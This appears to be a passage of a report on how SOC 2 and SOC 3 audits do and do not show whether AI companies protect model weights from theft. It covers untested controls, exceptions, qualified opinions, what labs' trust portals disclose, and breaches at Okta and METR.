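Five of the nine controls had no occasion to operate. OneMeta reported no security incidents (which two of the five controls concern), found no serious vulnerabilities to fix, destroyed no storage media and had no employees due for a performance evaluation. The other four were annual tasks that OneMeta had performed in June, before the period began. One was the review of who had access to its systems, which was untested and more than ten months old when Insight Assurance signed the report in May 2025.

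AICPA's guide for SOC 2 auditors has a paragraph on controls that "did not need to operate" during the period, according to the table of contents reproduced by the bookseller World of Books. In OneMeta's report, Insight Assurance covered the incident controls in a paragraph headed "Emphasis of Matter", just before its opinion. The auditor wrote that OneMeta had no incident that required its response and recovery procedures, so the auditor "did not test" whether they operated effectively. It also stated that this did not modify its opinion.

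This seems fair to the company, which should not get a worse opinion because nobody attacked it. But the favourable opinion then covers two criteria, incident response and recovery, without evidence of how OneMeta's staff handle a real incident. The paragraph also leaves out the other seven controls. A customer who read only the auditor's section would not learn that nobody had tested the access review.

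It is also hard to establish that a control had no occasion to operate. Spieler's *Attestation of non-occurrence* tells customers of the compliance-software company Strike Graph that, for a Type I report, they may upload a text file stating that it had none. Insight Assurance did more in its Type II examination of OneMeta, asking management and inspecting the incident log. But a log can also be empty because nobody noticed a break-in, so a lab whose weights had been stolen without its knowledge could show its auditor an empty log and receive the same entry, "No testing performed".

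### Rare events around model weights

A lab might export weights in bulk only a few times a year, when it opens a new data centre or sends a model to a cloud partner. The auditor can check every export, which removes the uncertainty of sampling for that year, but learns little about how the control will perform the next year. If a lab handled four exports correctly, and each had the same chance of going wrong, that chance could still be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

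Labs also need emergency access, which lets an engineer bypass the normal approvals when, say, the service fails at night. As a safeguard, someone typically reviews each use the next day. In a year without emergencies, the auditor would have no reviews to test, but a thief could still try to use the emergency account. The auditor should therefore also test what happens when someone opens the account, including whether the security team gets an alert.

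Two-person approval may operate every day, so the auditor could have hundreds of records to sample. However, the control only protects the weights if the second person refuses improper requests. A year with 300 approvals and no refusals might mean that every request was proper, or that the second person clicks "approve" without reading. The records look the same in both cases, so the lab could submit a few requests with poor reasons and see whether anyone objects.

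The response to an attempted theft is the hardest control to test, because the lab may go years without noticing an attempt. The lab could then receive several favourable Type II reports without its response being tested.

### Why a log of approved exports is not enough

Even when a rare event does occur, it may not appear in the records the auditor checks. Suppose a lab's log contains 40 exports of model weights, and the auditor finds a valid approval for each. This is strong evidence that the lab approved the exports in its log, but the auditor could not tell from it whether an engineer had also copied the weights to a personal account. An engineer who never asked for approval would not have created a log entry.

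The PCAOB describes the same problem in accounting. An auditor who samples recorded sales can't find sales that a company left out of its books. The auditor has to start from records that would include them, such as shipping documents, and check whether each shipment was recorded as a sale.

For model weights, the auditor could start from network records of every large transfer out of the systems that hold the weights, and look for a matching approval for each one. A transfer without an approval would be an exception, and possibly a security breach. The usual test starts from the paperwork and checks it against events, and a careful auditor would do both.

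The network records have gaps too. A thief could send the file in small pieces over several weeks or carry it out on a disk, and an administrator could delete the evidence. The auditor would need to check which routes the records cover, who can change them, and whether a copy goes to a system that administrators cannot reach.

### Settings and people

When software enforces a rule, the auditor can test it without waiting for a real export. Suppose the lab's system is meant to block any export that lacks a second approval. The auditor can submit a harmless test file with one approval and see whether the system blocks it. One attempt is much stronger evidence here than the sampling table implies, because the software treats every such request alike until someone changes it. The auditor still has to find out whether anyone changed the setting during the period and whether exports can bypass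 the check by another route.

Insight Assurance inspected OneMeta's settings for multi-factor login, encryption and the firewall, but its report gives no dates for these inspections. A setting that was correct in October might have been wrong in August. Insight Assurance also sampled changes to OneMeta's software and infrastructure and found that the company had approved them, which is some indirect evidence that the settings stayed in place.

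People are less consistent. When an alarm goes off at 3 a.m., the response depends on who is on duty, whether they have seen many false alarms that week, and whether they are willing to cut off a service customers are paying for. One good response is weak evidence of how another employee would act on another night.

Most defences against theft need both a program that detects unusual transfers and a person who decides what to do about them. The auditor can test the program 25 times in an afternoon by starting 25 harmless transfers. The people are harder to test often, because they soon learn to expect the tests.

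### Ways to produce better evidence

If real events are too rare to test a control, a lab can lengthen the examination period, stage events, or collect more evidence about the control's settings. Each of the methods below can fit into a SOC 2 examination, although the auditor's opinion may be narrower than readers expect.

| Method | What a good result would prove | How it fits into the examination |
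|---|---|---|
| Longer period | Staff did their annual and quarterly tasks | Management chooses a longer period |
| Simulated theft | Staff noticed and stopped this staged theft | Management lists the exercise as a control, and the auditor observes it or inspects the records |
| Penetration test or red team | These attackers failed, within their time limit and rules | The auditor inspects the findings and repairs, or uses its own specialist |
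| Canary file | Opening a decoy file raises an alarm | The auditor opens the decoy |
| Continuous monitoring | A setting was correct at every check | The auditor uses the tool's records after testing the tool |

A longer examination period is the simplest change. ANS Group's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2024) covers the year from August 2023 to July 2024. If OneMeta's examination had covered the same twelve months, it would have included the June access review. But a year contains only four quarterly reviews and may contain no attempted theft.

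Companies can test controls that rarely operate by simulating the events that would trigger them. OneMeta tests its incident response plan every year, and Insight Assurance inspected the notes from the test without finding an exception. It also inspected notes from a disaster recovery "tabletop exercise", in which participants talk through what they would do. Such notes are evidence that employees have discussed the plan, but they don't show whether anyone would notice an intruder.

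An unannounced drill would give better evidence. A few trusted employees could start copying a dummy file the size of the weights, and the auditor could time how long it took someone to stop them. But a security team that missed one theft in five would still have a 41% chance of passing four quarterly drills. Twelve successful monthly drills would lower the upper bound on its failure rate to 22%, provided the drills resembled real thefts and the staff did not recognize them.

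In a penetration test, experts look for exploitable weaknesses in named systems. A red team starts from a goal, such as copying the weights, and may try several routes, including tricking employees. Both can find unlogged paths that no sample of approvals would reveal. If the red team succeeds, the lab knows that at least one path exists, but a failure is harder to interpret because a real thief may have more time, more skill and fewer rules.

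An auditor who inspects a red team's report can confirm that the test took place and that the lab fixed what the team found. The resulting opinion covers the lab's testing programme, not whether the weights are safe from attack. OneMeta's list of controls includes monthly vulnerability scans but no penetration test, so companies can receive a favourable opinion without one. The AICPA's guide has a section on using the work of the auditor's own specialist. An auditor could bring in its own red team this way, and that team would be less dependent on the lab than one the lab had hired.

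A canary file is a decoy that no employee has a reason to open. A lab could store one under the name of an unreleased model and set an alarm to go off when anyone opens it. The auditor can test the alarm with little effort by opening the file. A year without an alarm is weaker evidence than a successful test, since an insider who knows where the real weights are would not touch the decoy.

Continuous monitoring software checks settings automatically, perhaps every hour. It could fill a gap in OneMeta's report by showing whether a setting was right for three months, not only when the auditor looked. According to the Journal of Accountancy article, auditors can already connect such tools to a client's systems and collect evidence automatically.

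The tools still need checking. AAFCPAs' *SOC Reports* (2026) warns that they help "assemble the picture" but do not verify that it is accurate, and cannot judge whether a documented control matches the company's real systems. MNCPA suggests that peer reviewers consider whether the auditor evaluated how management validated the monitoring tool's configuration. If a lab connected its production servers to the tool but not its research storage, the dashboard could show a full year of correct settings while anyone in the company could copy the weights.

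## How exceptions and qualified opinions reach the public summary

When a control fails a test, the auditor records an exception in the SOC 2 report. Readers of the SOC 3 report learn about the failure only if it is serious enough to change the auditor's opinion.

### One failed test

OneTrust, which sells privacy and compliance software, has a Type II report on its website covering 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025. The auditor, Schellman, examined the security, availability and confidentiality of OneTrust's platform and gave a favourable opinion. The report's last page contains management's response to one exception.

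| Part of the entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Control | Employees complete security awareness training when they join and every year afterwards |
| Criteria | CC1.4, on the competence of staff, and CC2.2, on internal communication |
| Test | Schellman inspected training records for 25 employees hired during the year |
| Result | One of the 25 had not completed the training on joining |
| Management's response | OneTrust agrees, blames a lapse in enrolment, and describes new procedures, training for its HR staff and internal checks |

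At 95% confidence, one failure in 25 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 18%. The exception could therefore be a single oversight or a sign that OneTrust regularly misses people. Management's explanation suggests a fault in the process, but Schellman states that it did not test management's response. Customers won't know whether the new procedures work until the next examination.

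Even when the result is "No exceptions noted", the test described may not cover the whole control. OneTrust lists an annual test of restoring data from backups as one of its controls. For that control, Schellman describes inspecting the disaster recovery plan and the latest test of that plan, in the same words it uses for a different control. The recovery test may have included restoring a backup, but Schellman does not mention one. A customer with the SOC 2 report can notice this and ask about it. A SOC 3 report on the same examination would leave out both the training exception and the backup entry.

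OneTrust's exception is not unusual. The contents list of the report from ANS (2024) also includes a section for management's response to testing exceptions.

### From exception to opinion

An exception does not automatically change the opinion. The auditor first looks for the cause, because a forgotten task and a deliberate bypass call for different responses. The index of AICPA's 2018 guide for SOC 2 auditors, which the bookseller PBookshop reproduces, lists deviations that result from intentional acts under the paragraphs on known or suspected fraud. If an engineer had skipped an approval in order to copy model weights, the auditor could hardly treat the exception as an isolated mistake in a sample of 25.

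The auditor then considers whether other controls serve the same purpose. Schellman warns in OneTrust's report that deviations "are not necessarily weaknesses in the total system of controls". To help ensure that its staff are competent, OneTrust also assesses candidates' skills at interview, checks their backgrounds and evaluates employees' performance every year. The auditor could reasonably conclude that one untrained employee did not outweigh these controls. But Schellman does not explain its reasoning in the report, so readers must infer it from the list of controls.

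If the remaining controls are not enough, the auditor has to decide how far the problem extends. According to *Types of Audit Opinions in SOC 2 Reports*, by the accounting firm Keiter, a qualified opinion means that the problem is material but confined to one area, such as managing software changes. An adverse opinion means that the problem is both material and pervasive. If the auditor cannot get enough evidence to decide, it issues a disclaimer, which states that it gives no opinion. Keiter says disclaimers are extremely rare and are mostly a risk for companies that start an examination without preparing for it.

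A company cannot formally fail a SOC 2 examination, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Can You Fail a SOC 2 Examination*, but a qualified opinion is still bad news. Linford & Co's *SOC Qualified Opinions & What they Mean for Your Organization* reports that clients often compare it to a "going concern" warning, in which an auditor doubts that a company will survive. Linford & Co considers a qualified opinion closer to a listed company's disclosure of a material weakness in its internal controls.

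Fixing a control late in the period does not necessarily prevent a qualified opinion, because a Type II opinion covers the controls "throughout" the period. If a lab fixes a broken access control in the tenth month, the auditor still has to judge how it worked in the first nine months.

Auditors have wide discretion over what counts as material. OneMeta received a favourable opinion even though it had removed access late in both cases its auditor checked. Removing access late seems more dangerous than missing one training course, yet a SOC 3 report on either company would give a favourable opinion and list no exceptions.

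The auditor also judges materiality against the company's commitments. If an AI lab has made promises only about customers' data, the auditor could properly leave the opinion unchanged after a failed review of who can access the research copies of the weights. The public would then not learn about the failure most relevant to weight theft.

### The wording of a SOC 3 report after a material failure

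An auditor can issue a SOC 3 report with a qualified or adverse opinion. In the index that PBookshop reproduces, the entry for SOC 3 reports under modifications to the auditor's report cites the same paragraph as the entry on modified opinions.

An auditor's opinion on management's assertion, like the one in OpenAI's SOC 3 report, could be favourable even if a control had failed. Suppose a lab's management stated that its controls were effective except for the review of access to model weights. The assertion would be accurate, so an auditor who judged only the assertion could call it fair, and a hurried reader would see a favourable opinion.

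The AICPA's general standard for examinations prevents a company from getting a clean opinion by admitting a problem in its assertion. According to CPA Academy, which trains accountants, a qualified or adverse opinion should address the subject matter even when the assertion acknowledges the problem, so the auditor would have to give its opinion on the controls themselves.

The PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), a standard for audits of financial statements, shows how a qualified opinion usually works. The auditor states that the accounts are presented fairly "except for" the effects of a named matter. A hypothetical equivalent for an AI lab might read, "Except that the lab did not promptly remove former project members' access to model weights, its controls were effective throughout the year." In an adverse opinion, the auditor would say that the controls were not effective.

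The public would therefore learn something from a qualified SOC 3 report that the lab would rather keep secret. The auditor could describe the failure in general terms and omit the names of systems, but it could not hide the subject of the exception without making the opinion meaningless. Schneider Downs' *How to Address a Modified Opinion in Your SOC Report* says that a modified opinion should raise questions that readers hope to answer by reading the rest of the report. A SOC 3 report does not include the auditor's tests, so readers would have nowhere to look for more detail.

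### When a company publishes nothing

SOC 3 reports are optional, so a company can avoid publishing a qualified one by not commissioning it. Few companies would pay for what Colby calls a marketing tool if it disclosed a failure. The qualified opinion would still appear in the SOC 2 report, but only readers with access to that report would see it.

Outsiders can learn little from a missing SOC 3 report, because very few companies publish one. Suppose that 100 companies complete an examination and ten receive a qualified opinion. None of the ten publishes a SOC 3 report, and neither do 95% of the other 90. Of the roughly 96 companies without a published report, ten, or 10.5%, have a qualified opinion, which is barely more than the 10% among all 100 companies.

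The result is different among companies that usually publish. Suppose that all 100 published a SOC 3 report last year, and that 90% of those with a clean opinion do so again. Nineteen companies stop publishing, nine with a clean opinion and ten with a qualified one, so 53% of those that stop have a qualified opinion. These figures are invented, but they show why it would help if a lab promised in advance to publish a report every year, whatever the result. A lab that broke this promise would at least have to explain why.

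It also helps to compare the periods covered by successive reports. A lab whose access review failed in March might want its next examination period to begin in April, which would leave out the failure. The AICPA's 2018 guide has twelve paragraphs on extending or modifying the period, some of which deal with deficiencies in the original period. An auditor may refuse the change. Outsiders can still see and ask about a gap between the end of one public report's period and the start of the next.

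### Incidents in the system description

Security incidents and exceptions can occur independently. An attacker might get past a control that operated as described, and OneTrust's untrained employee may never have caused any harm. The AICPA therefore requires management to disclose certain incidents separately, in the system description of the SOC 2 report.

The rule, known as DC4, requires management to give the nature, timing, extent and disposition (how the matter ended) of each significant incident during the period, according to *What's New with SOC 2* by the compliance-software company Secureframe. For a weight theft, this might mean stating that an intruder copied a model, when it happened, how many files the intruder took, and what the lab did afterwards.

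OneTrust says it had no incidents to disclose, but the rule limits what counts. OneTrust says only that it identified no significant incident that resulted from badly designed or ineffective controls, or that otherwise caused a significant failure to achieve its commitments. This could not include an attack that OneTrust did not notice or one that it stopped before any serious harm. As under CC7.3, a theft from a lab's training cluster might not count either, though the auditor could disagree.

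A SOC 3 report has no section where management must tell the public what went wrong during the year. If an incident reveals a material failure of the controls, the auditor must modify its opinion, and the public can learn of the failure from the modified opinion. If the controls were reasonable and an attacker still got past them, the SOC 3 report can carry an unqualified opinion for a year in which a serious break-in occurred. Other rules may require the lab to notify customers or regulators, but someone who relied only on the SOC 3 report would not know about the break-in.

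### Four exceptions in 120 controls

In a hypothetical example, an AI lab has included the storage for its model weights in the system boundary and promised to limit access to it. Its auditor tests 120 controls over a year and finds exceptions in four.

| Control | Criterion | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Security training for new employees | CC1.4 | One of 25 employees finished late |
| Testing of software changes | CC8.1 | One of 40 changes had no record of a test |
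| Annual review of suppliers | CC9.2 | One of eight reviews was two months late |
| Quarterly review of access to weights | CC6.3 | After one of four reviews, six researchers kept access for five months although a manager had rejected it |

97% of the lab's controls had no exceptions. The auditor can probably accept the first three exceptions as isolated, but it has to investigate the fourth, and it learns that the manager's decisions went to an engineer who had left the company.

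Suppose first that nobody at the lab can copy the weights without a second person's approval. The auditor finds that this rule worked in every case it tested, and complete server logs show that none of the six researchers opened the files during the five months. The auditor concludes that the lab's other controls kept the weights protected and gives a clean opinion.

Now suppose that any researcher with access can copy the weights while acting alone, and that the lab keeps no log of who opens them. The auditor finds the same four exceptions, but no other control limited what the six researchers could do, and nobody can establish what they did. The auditor decides that the lab did not meet CC6.3 and qualifies its opinion.

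| Reader | After a clean opinion | After a qualified opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Customer with the SOC 2 report | All four exceptions, with the tests | All four exceptions, with the tests, and the auditor's reason for the qualification |
| Public, if the lab publishes a SOC 3 report | A favourable opinion and no exceptions | The failure to remove access, in general terms; none of the other exceptions |
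| Public, if the lab publishes nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The two cases differ because of the auditor's judgement about the lab's other controls, which the public cannot see. A reader of the clean SOC 3 report could not tell this lab from one where all 120 controls had worked perfectly.

### Why leave exceptions out?

The AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports because uninformed readers might misunderstand them, and the same reasoning supports leaving isolated exceptions out of a public summary. A newspaper could accurately report that auditors had found four security failures at the invented lab, even though readers could learn almost nothing about the safety of the weights from three of them. An expert would ask how many cases the auditor had tested and which other controls had worked, but many readers would consider only the number of failures.

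Exceptions could also help attackers. The fourth exception reveals that researchers can keep access they should have lost, so a thief might try to recruit someone who recently left a project. This information is most useful before the lab fixes the problem, but even afterward, a detailed entry might show how the lab organizes its access.

These arguments are much stronger for some exceptions than for others. Anyone can read about OneTrust's missed training course, and it is hard to see how an attacker would use it or how a reader would misunderstand "one of 25". Readers are also less likely to misunderstand an exception if the auditor gives each sample size and explains why the exception did not change its opinion. An ordinary reader could follow a short explanation, which would be more informative than leaving the exception out, as a SOC 3 report does.

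Publishing exceptions would give management another reason to promise less. A lab could reduce the number of exceptions by replacing "we remove access within one day" with "we remove access promptly", or by dropping a demanding control.

### Publishing counts by criterion

As a compromise, labs could publish the number of exceptions under each criterion without describing the controls. The hypothetical lab would report one exception each under CC1.4, CC6.3, CC8.1 and CC9.2. Attackers would learn little, but outsiders would know that something had gone wrong with access permissions. Companies with good results already have reason to disclose this voluntarily. Goodfire, for example, announced that its auditor had identified no exceptions.

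Counting exceptions by criterion could count some of them twice. OneTrust, for example, lists its exception for one untrained employee under two criteria. Changes to the criteria could also make it harder to compare a lab's results over time. According to Secureframe's *SOC 2 Updates*, AICPA's draft would cut the number of criteria from 61 to 50 across all five categories.

More seriously, a count of exceptions treats them all alike. Under CC6.3, "one exception" could mean that six researchers kept access to the weights, or that one salesperson kept access to a customer list. Adding sample sizes would help readers distinguish one failure in 25 from two in two, but would not show whether the control was trivial or vital. The total number of controls under each criterion would not help much either, since companies can split one control into several.

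For model weights, a narrower disclosure would be more useful than a full set of counts. The auditor could state whether any exception affected a control over who can access or copy the weights, whether other controls compensated for the weakness, and whether the auditor retested the control after the repair. The retest matters because an auditor may otherwise leave management's response unchecked, as Schellman did at OneTrust. If the lab published the statement only after a successful retest, an attacker would learn of the weakness from it only after the lab had fixed it. The public would also wait longer for the news, and there would need to be a deadline after which the auditor reported the exception even if the lab had not fixed it.

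## What AI companies' trust portals disclose

AI companies currently publish far less than that. An outsider who wants to know whether a company has had a SOC 2 examination usually starts with its trust portal, a web page that lists its security documents and controls who can open them. Some companies also describe their reports in public help pages and announcements.

### The AI labs

Among companies whose main business is AI, OpenAI gives the most detail. It has announced two recent SOC 2 reports on its portal, one for January to June 2025 and one for July 2025 to June 2026. Both address security, availability, confidentiality and privacy, which are all the SOC 2 categories except processing integrity. The first report covers the API Platform and three business versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI refers readers to its product compliance table for the products covered by the second.

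The dates show that OpenAI has not skipped a bad month between the two periods, because the second starts the day after the first ends. The second period is also twelve months long, which is enough to include annual tasks. But OpenAI does not name the auditor, and only customers with an active account on the portal can view the latest report. Anyone can view its ISO 27001 certificate on the same portal. The certificate contains very little detail, so publishing it reveals nothing sensitive. The same would be largely true of a SOC 3 report.

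Anthropic lists "SOC 2 Type I & Type II" on a help page about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API, and directs readers to its trust portal to request copies. The page doesn't include dates, categories or the auditor's name. A separate help page covers the consumer plans. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, falls under one page or the other depending on the user's account, although it may well run on the same models either way.

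*Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), from the Texas Department of Information Resources, concerns cloud services for the state's agencies. According to its service description, both Claude for Enterprise and the API run in Anthropic's "SOC 2 Type II–assessed production environment". Anthropic probably supplied this wording. The word "production" suggests that the auditor examined the systems that serve customers, but doesn't establish whether the auditor also examined the systems where Anthropic trains and studies its models.

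Other labs publish only a sentence or two. xAI's *Security* page states, "We are SOC 2 Type 2 compliant." The sentence was the same in May and October 2026, though the company had replaced the name xAI with SpaceXSI in the page's text. A reader cannot tell whether an auditor finished a new examination during those five months. Mistral, a French lab, says it "complies with" SOC 2 Type II and invites readers to request its reports.

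Cohere, a Canadian lab, discloses more in its *Trust Center*. It keeps its SOC 2 report confidential but publishes a list of 49 controls. Eighteen state only that Cohere has a policy on some subject. Others are more specific, for example that an outside firm tests the production environment for weaknesses at least once a year, and that Cohere keeps development, staging and production separate. None of the 49 mentions model weights. According to the page, Secureframe's compliance software monitors the controls continuously, but the page includes no auditor's results, and its list may differ from the one in the SOC 2 report.

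### The cloud companies and Meta

Google, Microsoft and Amazon train their own models and rent computers to other labs. They have issued SOC reports as cloud providers for years, and their public pages include facts that most labs leave out. AWS's *SOC* page names Ernst & Young as the auditor and lists the same four categories as OpenAI. Google Cloud's *SOC 2* page names Ernst & Young and Coalfire. It mentions all five categories when explaining SOC 2 reports, but does not state which ones Google's own reports cover.

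The cloud providers also publish more often. Google issues a SOC 2 report every quarter and AWS every six months, and each report covers the previous twelve months. By their published timetables, the newest evidence is at most about five months old for Google and eight months old for AWS. If OpenAI keeps to a yearly cycle, its latest evidence will be at least a year old by the time the next report appears.

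Google lists well over 100 services in scope, including Gemini Enterprise, Gemini Code Assist and the platform through which customers use its generative models. These are all products that customers can buy. No entry covers the training of Gemini, but as with OpenAI's table, that absence proves little.

AWS and Microsoft each publish a SOC 3 report that anyone can read. According to Microsoft's *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 3*, the Azure report covers Azure, Dynamics 365, Power Platform and some Microsoft 365 services. AWS refers readers to its report for the full list of regions in scope, so outsiders can at least find out where the examined data centres are.

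Google Cloud's *SOC 3* page calls the SOC 3 "a public report" but tells customers to request it through the same tool as the SOC 2 report. The AICPA's rules allow anyone to read a general-use report such as the SOC 3, but do not require the company to distribute it.

Meta has several SOC reports, but apparently none on its AI models. Its *Llama API Data Commitments* describes the service's encryption, security testing and incident response plan but doesn't mention a SOC report. Meta's *Data Privacy & Security* page claims a SOC 2 Type II report for the WhatsApp Cloud API, through which businesses send messages, and its *Security on Messenger* describes another for the Messenger Platform. Meta therefore has experience with these examinations, so inexperience can't explain the apparent gap. Meta gives away the weights of its Llama models, so nobody needs to steal them, but an outsider who wanted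 the weights of a model Meta kept private would have to.

### The public pages compared

The table shows what was on the companies' public pages in October 2026. The entries for Anthropic, Mistral and Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of AI models) come from help pages and announcements, so their portals may contain more information.

| Company | Report | Categories | Period | Auditor | Products | Public SOC 3 | Who may request the SOC 2 |
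|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SOC 2 Type II | Security, availability, confidentiality, privacy | Jan–Jun 2025; Jul 2025–Jun 2026 | Not stated | API Platform and business versions of ChatGPT, among others | Not stated | Customers with a portal account |
| Anthropic | SOC 2 Type I and Type II | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API | Not stated | On request; conditions not stated |
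| Google Cloud | SOC 2 Type II | Not stated | Twelve months, renewed quarterly | Ernst & Young; Coalfire | Listed cloud services, including Gemini Enterprise | Described as public, but customers request it | Customers |
| Microsoft (Azure) | SOC 2 Type II | Not stated | Twelve months, renewed twice a year | Not stated | Azure, Dynamics 365, Power Platform, some Microsoft 365 services | Yes | Users of its Service Trust Portal |
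| AWS (Amazon) | SOC 2 over a period, so Type II | Security, availability, confidentiality, privacy | Apr 2025–Mar 2026 | Ernst & Young | 188 services | Yes | Customers who accept a confidentiality agreement |
| Meta (Llama API) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| xAI | SOC 2 Type II | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Customers who have signed a confidentiality agreement |
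| Mistral | SOC 2 Type II | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | On request; conditions not stated |
| Cohere | SOC 2 Type II, every year | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | On request, after a mutual confidentiality agreement |
| Goodfire | SOC 2 Type II | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | On request; conditions not stated |

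Most of the missing facts, such as which accounting firm signed a report or the day its period ended, could not help an attacker. An outsider could use the firm's name to check that it is licensed, and the dates to judge how old the evidence is. Security therefore doesn't explain why so many cells are empty. More likely, the companies see no need to publish these details because customers who ask for them get them from the report itself.

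### What an outsider can work out

OpenAI's announcements indicate that an independent auditor examined its API and business products under four categories, over eighteen months without a break. This rules out the possibility that OpenAI had a single examination that was never repeated, or that it has only a Type I report.

The announcements do not include the auditor's opinion. OpenAI writes that an auditor evaluated its products "to confirm that our controls align with industry standards". This describes the purpose of the examination but not its result, so a company could post the same sentence after receiving a qualified opinion.

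Members of the public, who have only the SOC 3 report, also cannot see exceptions or management's responses to them. Microsoft tells Azure customers to find those responses by searching the SOC report for the phrase "Management Response".

The public pages also do not show which environments the examination excluded, because they list only what is in scope. None of the pages in the table mentions model weights in connection with the company's SOC reports, so a reader concerned about weight theft cannot tell from them whether an auditor examined any copy of the weights.

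### "Compliant", "certified" and the badge

A company that calls itself "SOC 2 compliant" is making its own claim, usually without the date and named system that appear in an auditor's opinion, which a licensed firm signs.

The word also suggests a pass mark, which SOC 2 does not have. A company that received a qualified opinion on one criterion might still feel entitled to use the word because it met all the others, and readers without the report would have no basis for objecting.

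Companies also use other phrases, some of which mean less than they seem to. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* says that the company's practices "align with" the trust services criteria. A company could say that without hiring an auditor. OpenAI has hired one, as its portal makes clear, but a reader who saw only the marketing page would not know. WhatsApp says that its Cloud API is "certified under SOC 2", a common mistake that treats an attestation as a certificate. Stability AI, which makes image generators, similarly announced that it had completed its "SOC 2 Type II and SOC 3 certifications".

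A badge contains even less information than these phrases. Goodfire displays AICPA's SOC 2 badge under its announcement. Meta shows a SOC logo on a page about its headsets for businesses, next to the labels "ISO 27018 Certified by Schellman" and "ISO 27001 Certified by EY". The ISO labels name the certifying firm, which a reader could contact. A SOC logo alone does not show the report's type, categories or period, the product it covers, or the auditor's opinion. AICPA limits display of the logo to twelve months, but this is hard for outsiders to check when the page has no date.

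These claims are still reasonable grounds for believing that the examinations took place. A company that falsely announced a SOC 2 report would risk its contracts and perhaps legal action, and any large customer could expose it by asking for the document. The claims are much weaker evidence of what the auditors found.

### Goodfire's SOC 3 report and a few others

Goodfire is the only specialist AI company in the table that says it offers a public SOC 3 report. Its announcement doesn't name the auditor or the period covered, but the report should give both, along with the categories and the system examined, which would fill most of the empty cells in Goodfire's row.

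Goodfire's report may also be unusually relevant to model weights. Researchers who study how models work internally generally need the weights, and Goodfire has described running its tools on a model with a trillion parameters. If a partner gave Goodfire the weights of an unreleased model, those weights would be a customer's confidential data, and Goodfire's ordinary commitments to protect such data could cover them. A lab's own weights, by contrast, are not customer data. Readers would have to check the commitments in the SOC 3 report to see whether they cover a partner's weights.

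Stability AI says that both of its reports are available in its portal, and counts itself among "a small number of AI leaders" to have reached this standard. The *SOC 3 Report* (2026) page from Salesforce, which sells AI agents built into its business software, lists the public report's categories as security, availability and confidentiality, and its period as 1 January to 31 July 2026. But the page also gives 14 July as the date the entry was last updated. An auditor cannot test controls on days that have not happened yet, so one of the dates must be wrong or mean something other than it appears to. The opinion in the report would show which months the auditor examined.

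### Who may read the SOC 2 reports

Most of these companies offer their SOC 2 reports to customers. This suits the reports' purpose, but most people who might want to know about weight theft for other reasons can't read them.

The confidentiality agreement may be a bigger obstacle than the login. Anyone, including a journalist, can open an AWS account in a few minutes, but AWS, xAI and Cohere all require a confidentiality agreement before they show their reports. A journalist who accepted one could read the auditor's findings but not publish them. An academic could not cite the tests in a paper or show them to a reviewer, and two researchers who had each signed an agreement might not be free to discuss the report with each other. Reading the report could even be a disadvantage, because they would then have to be careful about discussing anything in it that they had also learned elsewhere.

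Members of the public have no practical way to obtain a lab's SOC 2 report. A stolen model could be used against people who have never bought anything from the lab and so have no contract through which to ask for evidence of its security. Customers are unlikely to ask on their behalf. A customer who noticed that the report left out research storage might not mind, and would in any case have to keep the omission confidential.

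The public can sometimes read a company's own unaudited answers to security questions instead. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026), xAI has had a self-assessment of Grok in the alliance's public registry since 19 January 2026. The form asks yes-or-no questions about security controls and leaves space for explanations. The auditor's tests are still available only under the confidentiality agreement.

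A few companies publish their full SOC 2 reports. CDCK (2026), the company behind the Discourse forum software, has posted its Type II report for June 2025 to May 2026 on its website, so anyone can read the auditor's opinion, the system boundary and every test without requesting access. AI labs have more to fear from skilled attackers than a forum company does, which gives them good reason not to publish full reports. They have no comparable reason to withhold the auditor's name, the dates, the trust services categories covered and whether the opinion was qualified.

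## Breaches at firms that held SOC 2 reports

Outsiders usually have to compare a company's account of a breach with its trust portal to tell whether its SOC 2 report covered the cause. Okta, OpenAI, CircleCI and LastPass have disclosed incidents that exposed customers' data, and all four advertise SOC 2 Type II reports without showing the auditor's opinion. METR is a useful fifth case because it posted its whole report.

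### Systems outside the examination

In March 2026, someone stole a key from a METR researcher's personal cloud server. This incident is the simplest to classify because the server was probably outside the system boundary and the theft happened seven months after the only date the auditor's opinion covers.

Okta runs login systems for other companies. From 28 September to 17 October 2023, an attacker had access to the separate system its support staff use to handle customers' problems. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), traced the attack to an employee who had signed in to a personal Google profile on a work laptop. The profile contained the username and password of a service account (an account meant for software rather than a person) that could view customers' support cases. The attacker most likely got the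 password by breaking into the employee's Google account or personal device.

The attacker opened files belonging to 134 customers. Some were recordings of browser activity that contained session tokens, which a website accepts as proof that a user has already logged in. The attacker used these tokens to take over sessions at five customers.

One of Okta's customers, 1Password, reported suspicious activity on 29 September, but Okta first suspected malware or phishing at 1Password. For 14 days, Okta's investigators missed the downloads in the logs. They were looking for the entry created when someone opens a file through a support case, but the attacker had used a separate Files tab, which creates a different entry. The investigators found the right entries after another customer, BeyondTrust, gave them an IP address that the attacker had used.

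Six weeks after disabling the account, Okta disclosed in *October Customer Support Security Incident* (2023) that the attacker had also downloaded a list of names and email addresses. Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the list covered nearly all of Okta's support users, although Okta had at first said the breach affected less than 1% of its customers. Customers in two environments built to stricter US government requirements were not on the list, according to *Piecing Together the Attack on Okta’s Support Unit* (Nahari, Thompson and Sultan, 2023). Either stricter controls or a separate support system might explain their absence.

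Okta had a SOC 2 report around this time. Okta (2024) lists SOC 2 Type II audits among the credentials it achieved or maintained in its 2024 financial year. The previous financial year ended on 31 January 2023 (Okta, 2023), so the breach fell within the 2024 year, but the SOC 2 report may have covered a different period. On its certifications page, Okta says it has had these audits every year since 2012 and that they cover the processes of "our service and our company".

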